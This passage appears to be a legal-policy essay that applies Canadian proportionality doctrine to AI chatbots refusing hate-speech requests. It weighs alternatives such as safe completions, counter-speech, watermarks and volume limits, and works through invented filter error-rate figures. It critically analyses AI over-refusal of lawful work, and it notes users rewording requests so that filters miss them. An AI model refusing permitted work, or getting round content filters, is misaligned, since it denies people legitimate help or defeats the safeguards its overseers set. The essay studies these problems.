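A company can fairly reply that a refusal is far milder than a prosecution, because the user gets no criminal record and can still write the text himself. Canadian judges do give milder measures more room. In *Sharpe*, McLachlin wrote that a criminal offence needs careful tailoring because a conviction has heavy consequences. In *Taylor*, Dickson accepted a slightly broader limit than the one in the Criminal Code because the purpose of human rights law is conciliation. By the same reasoning, a company can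 act without proof of intention, which it could rarely get.

But it does not excuse a company for ignoring evidence it already has, such as the novelist's hour of conversation about her plot. Dickson's tolerance also depended on procedure. Taylor had a hearing, written reasons and a clear warning before he faced any penalty, whereas a refused user may get one vague sentence. If the company also suspends accounts after several refusals, the restriction becomes more severe.

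A mild measure can also obstruct lawful expression more reliably than a harsh one. The hate-promotion offence deters a novelist only if she fears prosecution, and most novelists could write the sermon without being contacted by the police. An AI filter may block the sermon every time she asks.

Each loss is small, but there can be a great many. If a chatbot received a billion requests a day and wrongly refused one in every 10,000, to use invented numbers, it would turn away 100,000 lawful requests daily. A company therefore can't judge the restriction by looking at one disappointed user.

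### Whether competition corrects the mistakes

The fall in refusals between 2024 and 2025 is consistent with Steel and colleagues' argument that competition corrects over-refusal. The large differences between models in the Oversight Board's study also fit this argument, because a user who could not get a flyer from one model could often get it from another. However, refusals may also have fallen because models became better at distinguishing controversial content from hateful content, which could have happened without any users leaving.

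Competition is best at correcting mistakes that many customers notice. Millions of people ask chatbots about politics, but few ask for an antisemitic sermon, and a company may lose more from one newspaper story about the sermon than from all the novelists who cancel their subscriptions. The one-sided penalties in Bill C-34 would strengthen the incentive to refuse. So competition probably does more to correct refusals of controversial content than refusals of hateful text with a lawful use.

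Some users can't easily switch to another model. As the Oversight Board points out, other companies build products on these models, such as creative writing apps and customer service tools, and restrictions in the model can carry over into all of them. A novelist using such an app may not know which model refused her request, and paying for a different app won't help if it runs on the same model.

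A company that relies on the availability of competing chatbots also weakens its argument for rational connection. If a historian can easily get her summary from another chatbot, a propagandist can probably get his leaflet there too, so the refusal has prevented very little. The company could avoid this problem by showing that lawful users find alternatives more easily than hateful ones do, but propagandists are likely to be among the people most determined to find one.

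## Less restrictive alternatives to refusing

A refusal rule with sensible exceptions could still fail minimal impairment if a less restrictive measure would achieve the same goal. A company could have its model ask what a text is for, answer part of the request, or argue with the user. It could also label what the model writes, limit how much one person can generate, suspend accounts, or leave the moderation of hateful posts to the platforms where people publish them. Some of these measures could replace refusing a single request, while others are useful mainly against someone who wants a thousand texts.

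### What counts as an alternative

The rule that a less restrictive alternative must still achieve the objective "in a real and substantial manner" comes from the Supreme Court of Canada's *Alberta v. Hutterian Brethren of Wilson Colony* (2009). To prevent identity theft, Alberta required every licensed driver to have a photo in a facial recognition database. The Hutterites of Wilson Colony believed the Second Commandment forbade them from willingly having their photos taken, and proposed licences without photos, marked "Not to be used for identification purposes".

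Chief Justice McLachlin wrote that an alternative need not work exactly as well as the government's measure. Otherwise, a government could define its objective so precisely that no other measure would achieve it. The Colony still lost, four to three. The software checked that each driver held only one licence, so each missing photo made it easier for an impostor to get one. McLachlin thought the Colony's proposal for licences without photos would significantly compromise the objective.

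A chatbot company might similarly argue that propagandists would exploit any exception for novelists. But Alberta had evidence of how a fraudster could use the gap, and its database depended on being complete. A chatbot's filter already has many gaps, so one more exception would not undermine it in the same way. The company would have to show roughly how much more hateful text the exception would let through.

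In *RJR*, the tobacco advertising case, the government did not present this comparison, and the Supreme Court of Canada struck down its advertising ban. The Court said Parliament could have banned only advertising that sells a lifestyle or is aimed at children, or just required labels, which the health department thought preferable to a ban. McLachlin held that a complete ban passes only if the government shows that nothing less would achieve its objective. The government had studied the alternatives but refused to disclose the study, and she found it hard not to infer that the results hurt its case. Parliament then passed a narrower law, which the Court upheld in *Canada (Attorney General) v. JTI-MacDonald Corp* (2007).

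AI companies routinely compare versions of their products before release. If a company has tested a milder response to hateful requests than refusal and won't publish the results, its critics can fairly infer that the results weaken the case for refusing. McLachlin drew a similar inference in RJR-MacDonald, where the government withheld its studies of alternatives to a total ban on tobacco advertising.

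### Asking what the text is for

The simplest alternative is for a chatbot that receives an unexplained request for an antisemitic sermon to ask where the sermon will appear before deciding. An honest user would take a few seconds to answer and give up some privacy, since she may not want to describe an unpublished novel.

Instead of refusing to write a hateful sermon, a chatbot can ask what the sermon is for. It can't verify the answer, but if the user says the sermon is for a novel, it can write it as a scene, which a propagandist would then have to edit. That is a small obstacle for someone who wants one sermon. The question does almost nothing against bulk requests, because a script can submit the same false explanation a thousand times.

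There is also some evidence that judging requests by their apparent purpose is unreliable. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah et al., 2025) describes how OpenAI's o3 model handled two questions that asked for the same information about igniting a material used in fireworks. o3 answered the one that sounded like an engineering exercise and refused the one that sounded slightly more sinister. A user who learns which explanation works could exploit this weakness.

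### Answering in part

Yuan and colleagues, who work at OpenAI, proposed judging the model's answer instead of the user's intention. They trained GPT-5 to choose among a full answer, a *safe completion* that gives only general or harmless information, and a refusal that briefly explains itself and suggests something else. During training, each answer earned a reward:

**reward = helpfulness × safety**

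Both scores run from 0 to 1. A seriously unsafe answer scores 0 for safety and gets no reward, however helpful it is. A curt refusal might score 1 for safety but only 0.1 for helpfulness, for a reward of 0.1. If the model declines but offers a useful substitute that scores 0.6 for helpfulness, the reward is 0.6. Training therefore pushes the model away from bare refusals, even when it can't give the user what they asked for.

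To test this, the researchers took about 9,000 safety-related requests from real ChatGPT use, including some for hate speech, and had another model grade the answers. In a controlled comparison, they trained two otherwise similar models, one to refuse and one to give safe completions. On malicious requests, the safe-completion model was about as safe overall and scored more than one point higher for helpfulness on a four-point scale. Hate was among the categories where its safety on these requests improved most.

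This is strong evidence that a bare refusal is rarely the mildest workable response, but weaker evidence that a model can safely give people like the novelist what they need. Most of the ambiguous requests in the test concerned illicit behaviour such as hacking, and human reviewers checked results only from that category. Answers that offered only safety education or general guidance also scored two out of four for helpfulness, though they would not help the novelist finish a chapter.

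This method is also more limited for hateful text than for dangerous instructions. A model can explain how a weapon works in general and leave out the quantities, because the details are what make the instructions dangerous. A hateful sermon is dangerous because it is persuasive, which is also what the novelist needs it to be. A summary of a Nazi pamphlet may satisfy the historian, but the novelist might get only a scene with fragments of the sermon and the crowd's reactions. A general description of hateful comments is useless to the moderator training a classifier.

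Partial answers remain a good safeguard even when users make many requests, because a thousand summaries of a pamphlet are of little use to a hate campaign. They should also work fairly well when users reword a request, since the safeguard applies to what the model is about to write, however the request is phrased. Hateful content in polite language could still get through.

A company can also improve its refusals. *ALTSTEER* (2026) describes a method that refuses the same requests but steers the reply towards an explanation and constructive alternatives. This is kinder to the user, but a historian still does not get the summary she asked for.

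### Talking the user out of it

*Counter-speech* means answering hateful expression with argument, facts or an appeal to empathy. It seems an ideal alternative to refusing because the person it answers can still speak. How strongly the evidence supports it depends heavily on whether that person has agreed to a conversation.

AI-written replies to strangers have done poorly. *Generative AI may backfire for counterspeech* (Bär, Maarouf and Feuerriegel, 2024) describes a field experiment with 2,664 people who had posted hateful content on X. Some received a reply that Meta's Llama 3 model had written for their post, others received a stock message, and a control group received nothing. Each kind of reply either encouraged empathy or warned of consequences such as a damaged reputation.

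| Reply | Hateful posts per user in the next two weeks | Users who deleted the original post |
|---|---|---|
| None | 9.07 | 7.1% |
| Stock warning | 8.04 | 7.7% |
| AI-written warning | 9.16 | 5.2% |
| Stock appeal to empathy | 9.20 | 3.9% |
| AI-written appeal to empathy | 8.18 | 3.7% |

Only the stock warning significantly reduced hateful posting. The AI-written appeal to empathy made people significantly less likely to delete their post. The researchers made twelve comparisons with the control group, so one or two of these results could be due to chance. Even so, the results don't suggest that tailored AI replies work better than a stock warning. Bär and colleagues suspect that people recognised the replies as AI-written and resented them.

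Other research is more encouraging about counter-speech in general. Gennaro, Derksen and colleagues (2025), in *Counterspeech encouraging users to adopt the perspective of minority groups reduces hate*, report a field experiment in which replies of this kind reduced both hate speech and its spread. *Collective moderation of hate, toxicity, and extremity in online discussions*, a study of more than 130,000 German Twitter discussions, found the least hate after people simply stated an opinion without insults. The study did not assign replies at random, though, and people may be more likely to reply calmly in discussions that are already calm.

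Personalising the replies might help. *Contextualized Counterspeech Can Be More Persuasive Than Generic Counterspeech* (Cima, Miaschi and colleagues, 2026) tested 36 ways of generating replies to toxic Reddit comments. People rated some replies as more persuasive when the model had seen the conversation and ten of the user's earlier posts, but many other personalised versions did no better than generic ones, or did worse. The raters judged how persuasive the replies seemed, and nobody measured whether the toxic users changed.

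Members of targeted groups may also judge a reply differently from other readers. Damo, Cabrio and Villata (2025) found such a gap in *Beating Hateful Narratives on Social Media with Facts*. Basing the replies on human rights documents narrowed the gap but did not close it.

The largest trial used celebrities instead of AI. Jahani, Kolic and colleagues (2026), in *Celebrity messages reduce online hate and limit its spread*, followed 73,136 X users in Nigeria who had engaged with ethnic hatred. Half were eligible to see short videos in which Nigerian celebrities promoted tolerance. Hateful posts in that half fell by 2.5%, or by an estimated 5.5% among people who received a video, and most of the reduction lasted another four months. But the users whose posts had been most hateful did not change significantly. Total posting also fell by 4.6%, so the campaign may have made people post less of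 everything. That would weaken its main advantage over a restriction, which is that it leaves lawful speech alone.

Longer conversations with an AI have worked better. For *Short Dialogues with AI Reduce Belief in Antisemitic Conspiracy Theories*, Rabb, Levontin and colleagues recruited 1,224 Americans who believed at least one such theory. Some discussed it with a version of Claude instructed to debunk it, and their belief fell by 16% compared with people who chatted about working from home. About half of the change remained a month later. ADL (2025), the anti-hate organisation that supported the study, also announced a 25% improvement in attitudes towards Jews. That figure applies only to the 266 participants who began with unfavourable views, and attitudes did not change significantly across the whole sample. The debunking also worked less well on people with the strongest antisemitic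 beliefs.

A third group in this experiment received only a statement that their belief was a dangerous conspiracy theory, which is close to what a chatbot does when it refuses a request and calls it hateful. The statement lowered belief by roughly four points on a 100-point scale, while the conversation lowered it by 13.

Facts may not be the best way to counter every prejudice. In *Deep Canvassing Using AI Reduces Prejudice Toward Undocumented Immigrants*, Costello, Pennycook and colleagues had an AI talk with Americans about immigration. Prejudice fell slightly, and a difference of about 2.6 points out of 100 remained five weeks later. Attitudes changed most after the AI told an immigrant's story, whereas purely informational exchanges did not predict any change. *Synthetic Contact with AI Reduces Cross-Partisan Animosity* (2026) reports a similar reduction in hostility between political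 parties, which are not protected groups, using a chatbot that was no friendlier than one that talked about cats and dogs.

These results matter most when a user wants to discuss a hateful belief. If he asks a chatbot to explain how Jewish bankers control the world, a refusal doesn't challenge the belief, but an honest conversation has a fair chance of weakening it. Refusing would therefore be more restrictive and probably less effective.

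The results provide little evidence about how to respond to a user who wants a poem mocking immigrants, because participants in the trials had agreed to a conversation. The user can delete any rebuttal the chatbot adds to the poem, and a chatbot that argues with him instead of writing it has still refused. Arguing would also have no effect on a script that requests five hundred posts.

### Labels

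A company could let its model refuse less often and mark what it writes as AI-made. A user can remove a visible notice by copying only the text. A *watermark* is harder to remove because it is in the wording itself. The model slightly favours certain words in a pattern that readers don't notice but a detector with the right key can find. Having another model rewrite the text usually weakens the pattern, and someone who runs an open model can leave the watermark out.

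Labels suited tobacco because the manufacturer controlled the package until the customer bought it, and because the labels described the harm itself. A label on a hateful post identifies it as machine-written, which does not make it less insulting to the people it attacks.

Labels would be more useful against campaigns. If three hundred comments that seem to come from different citizens demand that a mosque close, readers may think the town wants it closed. A watermark could reveal that one model wrote them all, but only if the platform checks for it and the campaigner hasn't removed it. Labelling also burdens every honest user, including someone who relies on AI to write in a second language, whom readers may take less seriously as a result.

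### Limits on volume and action against accounts

A company worried about campaigns could limit how many texts each account can get instead of refusing them all. Suppose a chatbot would write each account up to five hostile speeches a day about a protected group, provided they were for fiction or teaching. Few novelists would notice the limit. Someone who wanted 1,000 speeches in a day would need 200 accounts, which would take almost seven hours to open at two minutes each. These numbers are invented, but they show how a limit can put most of the burden on the person who causes the problem.

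A limit on hateful texts is only as reliable as the detector that recognises them. The company could instead limit any request for many versions of the same message in different people's voices, whatever the subject. Coded language would not defeat this rule, because nobody has to decide whether the text is hateful. But the rule would inconvenience a teacher who wants forty practice dialogues, so the company would have to set the limit high enough for ordinary work.

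A campaigner can get around either limit by having an open model reword each of his five texts two hundred times. He can also get around a refusal by using the open model from the start. The legal comparison is between the limit and the refusal, so a weakness they share is no reason to prefer the refusal.

Suspending accounts goes further, because it responds to a person's conduct over time. *X under Musk's leadership* (2025) summarises earlier research which found that when X removed prominent users who often posted offensive speech, their followers became less toxic, and that when Reddit banned hateful communities, hate speech fell across the site. Those bans took away an audience, which is hard to replace, whereas a user suspended from a chatbot loses a writing tool and can open another the same day.

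It is also unclear whether suspension is milder than refusal. It affects far fewer people, but each of them may lose a tool they need for work. A fair system would follow *Taylor* and warn people before punishing them. The company would tell the user exactly what to stop, suspend the account only if the user continued, and have a human hear any appeal.

### Leaving it to the platforms

The least restrictive alternative is for the chatbot to write what users ask for and let social media platforms deal with what users post. Text that users keep to themselves would harm nobody. When they do post it, the platform knows who posted it, who is reading it and how readers react, while a chatbot can only guess.

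This alternative depends on platforms moderating effectively. Jahani and colleagues point out that harmful posts can spread faster than anyone can review them, and that enforcement is uneven across languages. Damo and colleagues note that Meta decided in January 2025 to scale back moderation and fact-checking. *X under Musk's leadership* found substantial hate on that platform and no reduction in inauthentic accounts. Automated detectors miss much deliberately altered text, and they miss more of it as the number of posts grows. Moderators and the people under attack then bear the burden.

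Platforms also can't stop a flyer that someone puts through a letterbox, as Whatcott did, or a reply that a chatbot such as Grok publishes itself. A company can therefore rule out relying on platforms when text is plainly meant for distribution, but this is harder to justify when the text may never leave the user's computer.

### What it costs to watch users

A chatbot that judges one message at a time can't detect mass generation, because the pattern appears only across many requests. The two hundredth comment about a mosque may look as harmless as the first. Volume limits and action against accounts suit this problem better than a single refusal, but they require the company to track users' activity.

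The more determined the people a company wants to stop, the more it has to monitor its users. A limit within one conversation requires no data from outside it, while a daily limit requires a count for each account. To discover that one person is behind 200 accounts, the company would have to compare their devices, payment details and writing. Steel and colleagues describe consumer apps as tied to a logged-in account, so counting is easy there. Through an API, the AI company may see only the account of the business that built the app, so that business would have to monitor its own users.

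Keeping a record of users who ask about hateful content, instead of refusing some requests, could silence more people. People ask chatbots about their religion, their sexuality and insults they have received, and some will stop asking if they know about the record. A gay teenager who keeps asking what a slur means could end up on the same list as someone who generates slurs for a campaign. A record also lasts longer than a refusal, and it can leak or the police can demand it.

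Whether an alternative is less restrictive depends on what a person objects to, as the Hutterites' case shows. Alberta offered them driver's licences with no photo on the card, provided it could keep their photos in a database. The province regarded this as a concession, but it was hardly one for people who objected to being photographed at all. Similarly, a historian may prefer an occasional refusal to a permanent record of her questions about Nazism.

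A company can reduce the intrusion on privacy by storing a count of requests instead of their text and deleting the count after a day. Staff would read conversations only after an account had passed a high threshold, and users would know the rule. This system would miss a patient campaigner who used many accounts. The company could offer a verified account with a higher limit to a moderator who needs three hundred examples, so that only people who want unusual volume have to identify themselves.

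### What a company would have to rule out

Whether a company has to explain why an alternative would not work depends on what the user has asked for.

| Alternative | For a single request | For bulk requests |
|---|---|---|
| Asking the purpose | Yes, unless the purpose is already clear | No, since a script can repeat a false answer |
| Partial answer or added context | Yes | Yes, if the user could work from a summary or a few examples |
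| Conversation | Yes, if the user wants to discuss a belief | No |
| Labels | No, since they are easy to remove | Only as an addition to other measures |
| Volume limit | Yes, if the company's reason for refusing is the risk of campaigns | Yes |
| Account action | No, since one request is weak evidence of misuse | Yes, but the company may reject forms that need extensive monitoring |
| Leaving it to platforms | Yes, if the text may stay private | No, given how much altered text detectors miss |

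There are few alternatives to refusing a request for a flyer telling neighbours that Somali families are vermin. The purpose is clear, a partial version would still be hateful, and no platform will review the flyer. The company can refuse at once, and should offer to help with any real complaint behind the request, such as noise or parking. Simply refusing to summarise the historian's pamphlet fails this part of the test, because a summary is already a partial answer and so is less restrictive than a refusal.

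The volume limit is the alternative companies will find hardest to dismiss. If a company refuses the novelist's one sermon because others might request a thousand, its reason supports limiting how many each user can request. To justify refusing even one, it would need evidence that a refusal prevents harm that a limit would not. Once a user has passed a reasonable limit, refusing further requests is easy to defend. The company need not try to identify every user first, because that would burden far more people than the refusal does.

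## Weighing benefit against loss, with a worked example

A company that uses milder measures wherever they work still has to decide how strictly to filter the remaining requests. A filter typically scores each request for how hateful it seems and refuses everything above a threshold. If the company lowers the threshold, the filter stops more hateful requests but also refuses more lawful ones.

Two steps of the Oakes test therefore conflict. Loosening the filter weakens its rational connection to the objective because it prevents less hateful text, while tightening it impairs expression more because it turns away more novelists and historians. The conflict gets worse once propagandists learn to word their requests to score low, because the company can then catch them only by refusing low-scoring requests, most of which are lawful.

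Courts are lenient enough at both steps that several thresholds might pass. The choice among them then depends on the final balancing, which has included actual benefits since *Dagenais*.

### An example with illustrative figures

The figures in this example are invented. Suppose a chatbot receives 1,000,000 requests about protected groups, and 5,000 of them seek hateful text that the company's rule rightly covers. The chatbot's filter stops 80% of these and wrongly refuses 1% of the other 995,000. It stops 4,000 hateful requests and turns away 9,950 lawful ones, or about 2.5 wrong refusals for every correct one.

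The filter treats 99% of lawful requests correctly, but lawful requests outnumber hateful ones by 199 to 1, so a small error rate still produces many errors. If 50,000 of the million requests were hateful, the same filter would stop 40,000 of them and wrongly refuse 9,500 lawful ones, or about one mistake for every four successes. To judge whether a filter is justified, a company therefore needs to know how common hateful requests are among its users, as well as the filter's error rates.

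Now suppose that users adapt, and the filter stops only 40% of the original 5,000 hateful requests. It still wrongly refuses 9,950 lawful requests, about five for every hateful request it stops. The company tightens the filter until it stops 80% again, but it then wrongly refuses 4% of lawful requests. That is 39,800 mistakes for 4,000 successes, or about ten to one.

Tightening the filter looks even worse if the company counts only the change in refusals. It stops 2,000 more hateful requests and refuses 29,850 more lawful ones, or about 15 lawful requests for each hateful one. This ratio is the one to use when deciding whether to tighten, because the ten-to-one average includes hateful requests that the filter was already stopping.

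Some of the people the filter stops will get equivalent text elsewhere. If half of them do, the net effect is half the number of requests stopped, and every ratio doubles.

| Filter | Hateful requests stopped | Lawful requests refused | Mistakes per success | Mistakes per success after substitution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 4,000 | 9,950 | 2.5 | 5 |
| After adaptation | 2,000 | 9,950 | 5 | 10 |
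| Tightened after adaptation | 4,000 | 39,800 | 10 | 20 |
| Loosened after adaptation | 1,000 | 1,990 | 2 | 4 |

The last column makes the filter look slightly worse than it is because it assumes that only hateful users find substitutes. If half of the wrongly refused users also got their answers elsewhere, the ratios would return to their earlier values, although the filter's benefit and harm would both be halved. The true ratios probably lie between these two cases, since a propagandist is likely to search harder than a student.

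A filter's error rates can also change when nobody is trying to evade it, as Shen and colleagues found when they compared GPT-3.5's writing with GPT-4's. A company that filters its model's answers should therefore measure the error rates again whenever it changes the model.

### Why the ratio does not decide the matter

The loosened filter has the best ratio of the four, but it lets through 80% of hateful requests. It stops the other 20% and wrongly refuses 0.2% of non-hateful requests, or two wrongful refusals for each hateful request stopped. A company could improve the ratio further by refusing only users who say they want to spread hatred, but it would then prevent almost no hateful content.

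The ratio also treats a wrong refusal and a hateful text as equally bad. A student who has to reword a question may lose half a minute, while a post calling her family vermin could frighten them for months. On the other hand, many of the hateful texts would never have left the user's screen. One way to take account of this is to ask how much worse a published hateful text must be than a wrong refusal for the filter to do more good than harm:

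**break-even weight = wrong refusals ÷ (hateful requests stopped × share not replaced × share that users would have published)**

Suppose users would have published one in ten of the texts. With half replaced by substitution, the original filter prevents 200 published texts (4,000 × 0.5 × 0.1). The break-even weight is 9,950 ÷ 200, or about 50. Many people would accept that a published hateful text is 50 times as bad as a typical wrong refusal. Tightening the filter after adaptation is much harder to defend, because it prevents only another 100 published texts and causes 29,850 more wrong refusals, which gives a break-even weight of about 300.

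These averages hide large differences in how far texts spread. Suppose 199 of the 200 texts would have reached ten people each and the other would have reached 100,000. That one text would account for 98% of the readers, so most of the filter's benefit would depend on whether it stopped that text. According to the selection argument, determined users are the most likely to get past the filter, and they may also be the best at finding an audience. The hateful texts the filter stops may therefore do less harm on average than the ones it misses.

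Wrong refusals also differ in whom they affect, and may fall mostly on certain groups or even on people at random. In *Algorithmic Arbitrariness in Content Moderation*, Gomez, Machado and colleagues (2024) trained toxicity classifiers several times, changing only the random seed, a number that sets the starting point for training. The versions were about equally accurate on average, but the decision on about 30% of texts could change with the seed. This happened more often with texts mentioning LGBTQ topics than with texts tagged as misogynistic or misandrist. The versions sometimes disagreed even when all the human reviewers had agreed.

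Ordinary requests may be easier to classify than the texts in that experiment. Still, two filters that each wrongly refuse 1% of lawful requests could refuse quite different people, and the company would have no reason to give a user whom only one of them refused. It could train several versions and take a majority vote, as Gomez and colleagues mention. It could also have the chatbot ask a question before refusing when the versions disagree.

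### Judging a rule by its errors

The legal scholar Evelyn Douek (2021), in *Governing Online Speech*, argues that we should judge large-scale speech rules as systems, by the number and kind of errors they make. Social media companies originally tended to treat each post as protected unless it fell into a narrow forbidden category. Douek thinks this approach is unworkable given the volume of online speech. In the last quarter of 2020, Facebook acted on more than 105 million pieces of content, or over a million a day. Even an excellent process would make many mistakes at that rate.

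Douek's opening example is Facebook's ban on advertisements for medical face masks, announced in March 2020 to stop people profiting from the pandemic. Facebook's automated systems blocked volunteers sewing masks for medical workers, while some scammers' advertisements kept running. Critics could point to either mistake, but neither showed that the ban was wrong. For Douek, the useful questions are how many errors are acceptable, and whether Facebook should prefer to block some volunteers or to miss some scammers.

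She quotes a study for the European Parliament which explains that, at a given level of technical performance, a company can usually catch more forbidden content only by wrongly removing more permitted content. This applies even to images of child sexual abuse, which almost everyone agrees should come down. The internet company Cloudflare faced this trade-off when it offered websites a tool for detecting such images. A strict matching threshold would miss some of them, and a loose one would overwhelm investigators with false reports. Cloudflare let each website choose its own threshold. An AI company could similarly let a children's tutor and a novelist's writing tool use different thresholds, since the share of hateful requests and the harm from a mistake differ between them.

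Douek argues that legal systems have always planned for some violations of individual rights, through burdens of proof and decisions about how much to spend on courts, in reply to the objection that nobody should plan in advance to violate a right such as free expression. In a prosecution for hate promotion, for example, the Crown must prove beyond a reasonable doubt that the accused wilfully promoted hatred. That standard lets some hate-mongers go free to reduce the risk of convicting innocent people. The filter in the example errs in the opposite direction, because more than two-thirds of the people it refuses have done nothing wrong. A company can defend that trade-off only because a refusal is much milder than a conviction.

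A company could excuse carelessness by saying that errors are inevitable. In 2020, Facebook left up a militia's page calling for people to bring weapons to a protest in Kenosha, Wisconsin, and Mark Zuckerberg called this an "operational mistake". Journalists later learned that users had reported the militia's event 455 times, 66% of all the event reports Facebook received that day. Douek uses the case to show why outsiders need information about the whole system. She writes that "accepting errors does not mean accepting all errors", and that some products may not be worth offering because they are too hard to moderate.

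In a later article, *Content Moderation as Systems Thinking* (2022), Douek argues that lawmakers should look beyond correcting individual errors to the decisions that come before any particular case. For a chatbot, those include where to set the threshold and what instructions to give the people who rate its answers. The Berkman Klein Center's *Of Systems Thinking and Straw Men* (2023) quotes a reply by another legal scholar, Kate Klonick, that merely describing some things as "systemic" is not systems thinking.

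Douek's argument about what to measure is convincing, and the calculations above require the error rates she asks for. But a historian whose request the filter refused deserves a correction even if the filter performs well on average.

### Weighing things that have no common unit

Some legal philosophers think the final balancing makes no sense because free expression and protection from hatred have no common unit. Justice Antonin Scalia of the United States Supreme Court compared such balancing to "judging whether a particular line is longer than a particular rock is heavy". Stavros Tsakyrakis, in *Proportionality: An Assault on Human Rights?*, calls proportionality "a misguided quest for precision and objectivity". He thinks it assumes that judges can resolve conflicts between values by measuring them on one scale.

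Grégoire Webber put the objection more precisely in his 2009 book *The Negotiable Constitution*. If one law brings all the benefits of another and interferes less with people's interests, there is reason to prefer it. But if each law is better in some respect, he wrote, "reason cannot determine the choice", and a legislature simply has to choose. His 2015 essay *Proportionality, Balancing, and the Cult of Constitutional Rights Scholarship* argues that the principle of proportionality "conceals more than it reveals".

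If two filters stop the same hateful requests, Webber would have no difficulty preferring the one that makes fewer mistakes. But he would say that reason can't settle whether to tighten the filter after users adapt, because the tighter filter stops more hatred and also refuses more lawful requests. He would object that using the break-even weight of 300 only makes a choice look like a calculation.

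Möller (2012), in *Proportionality: Challenging the Critics*, replies that almost every policy is better in some respects and worse in others, so if Webber were right, we could hardly ever use reason to guide a political decision. Möller borrows a distinction from the philosopher Jeremy Waldron. Two values are *strongly* incommensurable if neither outweighs the other and they are not equal either, which leaves no basis for choosing. They are *weakly* incommensurable if they have no common unit but we can still give reasons for preferring one in a particular case. Möller thinks the critics have shown only that values are often weakly incommensurable.

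Möller illustrates this with *Hatton v. United Kingdom*, in which people living near Heathrow Airport complained that night flights disturbed their sleep. The European Court of Human Rights first ruled for the residents, but its Grand Chamber later ruled for the government. Möller argues that under a simple comparison of costs and benefits, the government would have won easily because night flights were valuable to the economy. In his view, the judges found the case hard because they were asking how much noise it is fair to impose on some people for the benefit of others. He regards that as moral reasoning, and as an ordinary meaning of "balancing".

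Möller also points out that a common unit would not always help. A surgeon may not kill one patient and use that patient's organs to save five others, even though both sides are measured in lives. Similarly, even if we knew exactly how bad a wrong refusal was, we might object to a filter that achieved the best overall balance of benefit and loss by refusing nearly every gay user.

Tsakyrakis also objects that balancing gives weight to interests that should have none. He cites a case in which the European Court weighed freedom of expression against Austrian Catholics' interest in not being offended by a film they did not have to watch. Möller agrees that the Court probably should have disregarded that interest, but says the test allows judges to do so when they ask whether the objective is legitimate. Similarly, if a chatbot company's filter blocks an atheist's essay, the company shouldn't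 count sparing believers' feelings as a benefit, because its objective is to reduce detestation and vilification.

Another reply comes from game theory. *Incommensurability, Proportionality, and Rational Legal Decision-Making* (2011) proposes using the Nash bargaining solution, at least in some circumstances, to weigh values that we can't reduce to one another. This method measures each side's gain from what it would get without an agreement, then selects the option for which the product of the two gains is largest. The result stays the same if either side's gains are measured in a different unit.

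To apply this to the decision to tighten the filter, suppose that without an agreement the targeted groups would have no filter and lawful users would face 50,000 wrong refusals. Leaving the filter alone scores 2,000 × 40,050, or about 80 million, and tightening it scores 4,000 × 10,200, or about 41 million. But if lawful users' starting point is a chatbot that refuses all 995,000 of their requests, tightening scores higher, by about 3.8 billion to 2 billion. The method needs no common unit, but people who disagree about the filter will now disagree about the starting point.

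The critics are right that no calculation can produce the weight a company should give to a hateful text. But people can still argue about whether 50 or 300 is reasonable, and this is easier if the company has published the figure its filter implies. Strong incommensurability would not help the company either. Möller says that judges faced with it should accept the choice of an elected legislature, but the company is not elected. Douek similarly says that private platforms have no public mandate for this kind of balancing and no particular skill at it. She still thinks they can't avoid it, because any rule they write will favour some interests over others.

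Even if a company's decision depends mostly on moral argument, following the steps of the test makes it harder to skip a relevant question. Möller considers the case of a Ms. Pretty, who had motor neurone disease and wanted her husband's help to end her life. He finds that a direct moral argument about the British ban on assisted suicide would have to address which reasons for the ban count, whether the risk of abuse is real and whether safeguards could reduce it. A proportionality test covers the same questions in a fixed order.

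### A public justification for one refusal

Suppose a developer account asks a model for 10,000 variants of a post calling a religious minority vermin. The company could publish the following statement, in which italics mark the claims that need evidence.

> A developer asked our model, through the API, for 10,000 variants of a social media post calling a religious minority vermin. We refused under our published rule against text likely to expose a protected group to detestation and vilification. This limits what the developer can express with our product, so we owe reasons. Our objective is to reduce the amount of text reaching the public that leads people to detest or vilify protected groups. *Such text contributes to discrimination and sometimes to violence*, and calling people vermin clearly vilifies them. The refusal is rationally connected to this objective because someone who wants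 10,000 wordings of one post probably means to publish them as if they came from many people. *Some people who make such requests give up or publish less after we refuse*, though others will use a model we do not control. The refusal meets the minimal impairment test because less restrictive measures would not be enough. The developer could lie if we asked about the purpose, another model could turn a few samples into thousands, labels are easy to delete, and *platforms would fail to detect many of the variants*. Moderators and researchers can apply for a verified account, and *we approve most genuine applications within a week*. We have not suspended the developer, who can appeal to a member of our staff. In the final balancing, the developer loses one batch of posts and can still use our model to criticise the minority's beliefs or leaders. *In a sample of similar requests, few were for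 research or moderation.* We judge that the chance of preventing or shrinking a hate campaign outweighs this loss. We will publish our evidence for the claims in italics and change our practice if it does not support them.

The studies of Facebook in Germany and VK in Russia give some support to the company's claim about violence, and the HateBench experiments give some support to its claim about platforms. The claims about verified accounts and similar requests depend on the company's own records, which an outsider would need to check.

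The claim that some people give up is the weakest, because a developer who can write a script to request 10,000 posts can probably also run an open-weight model. The company should at least check its logs for refused accounts that come back with a reworded bulk request.

Even if most campaigners go elsewhere, the balance is much better than it was for the general filter. Suppose the company receives 100 bulk requests like this one, 90 from campaigners and ten from researchers or moderators who have not verified their accounts. If it refuses them all and 80% of the campaigners switch to another model, it prevents 18 campaigns and wrongly refuses ten legitimate requests. Each of those campaigns could have produced thousands of posts, while the ten researchers and moderators can still apply for verified accounts.
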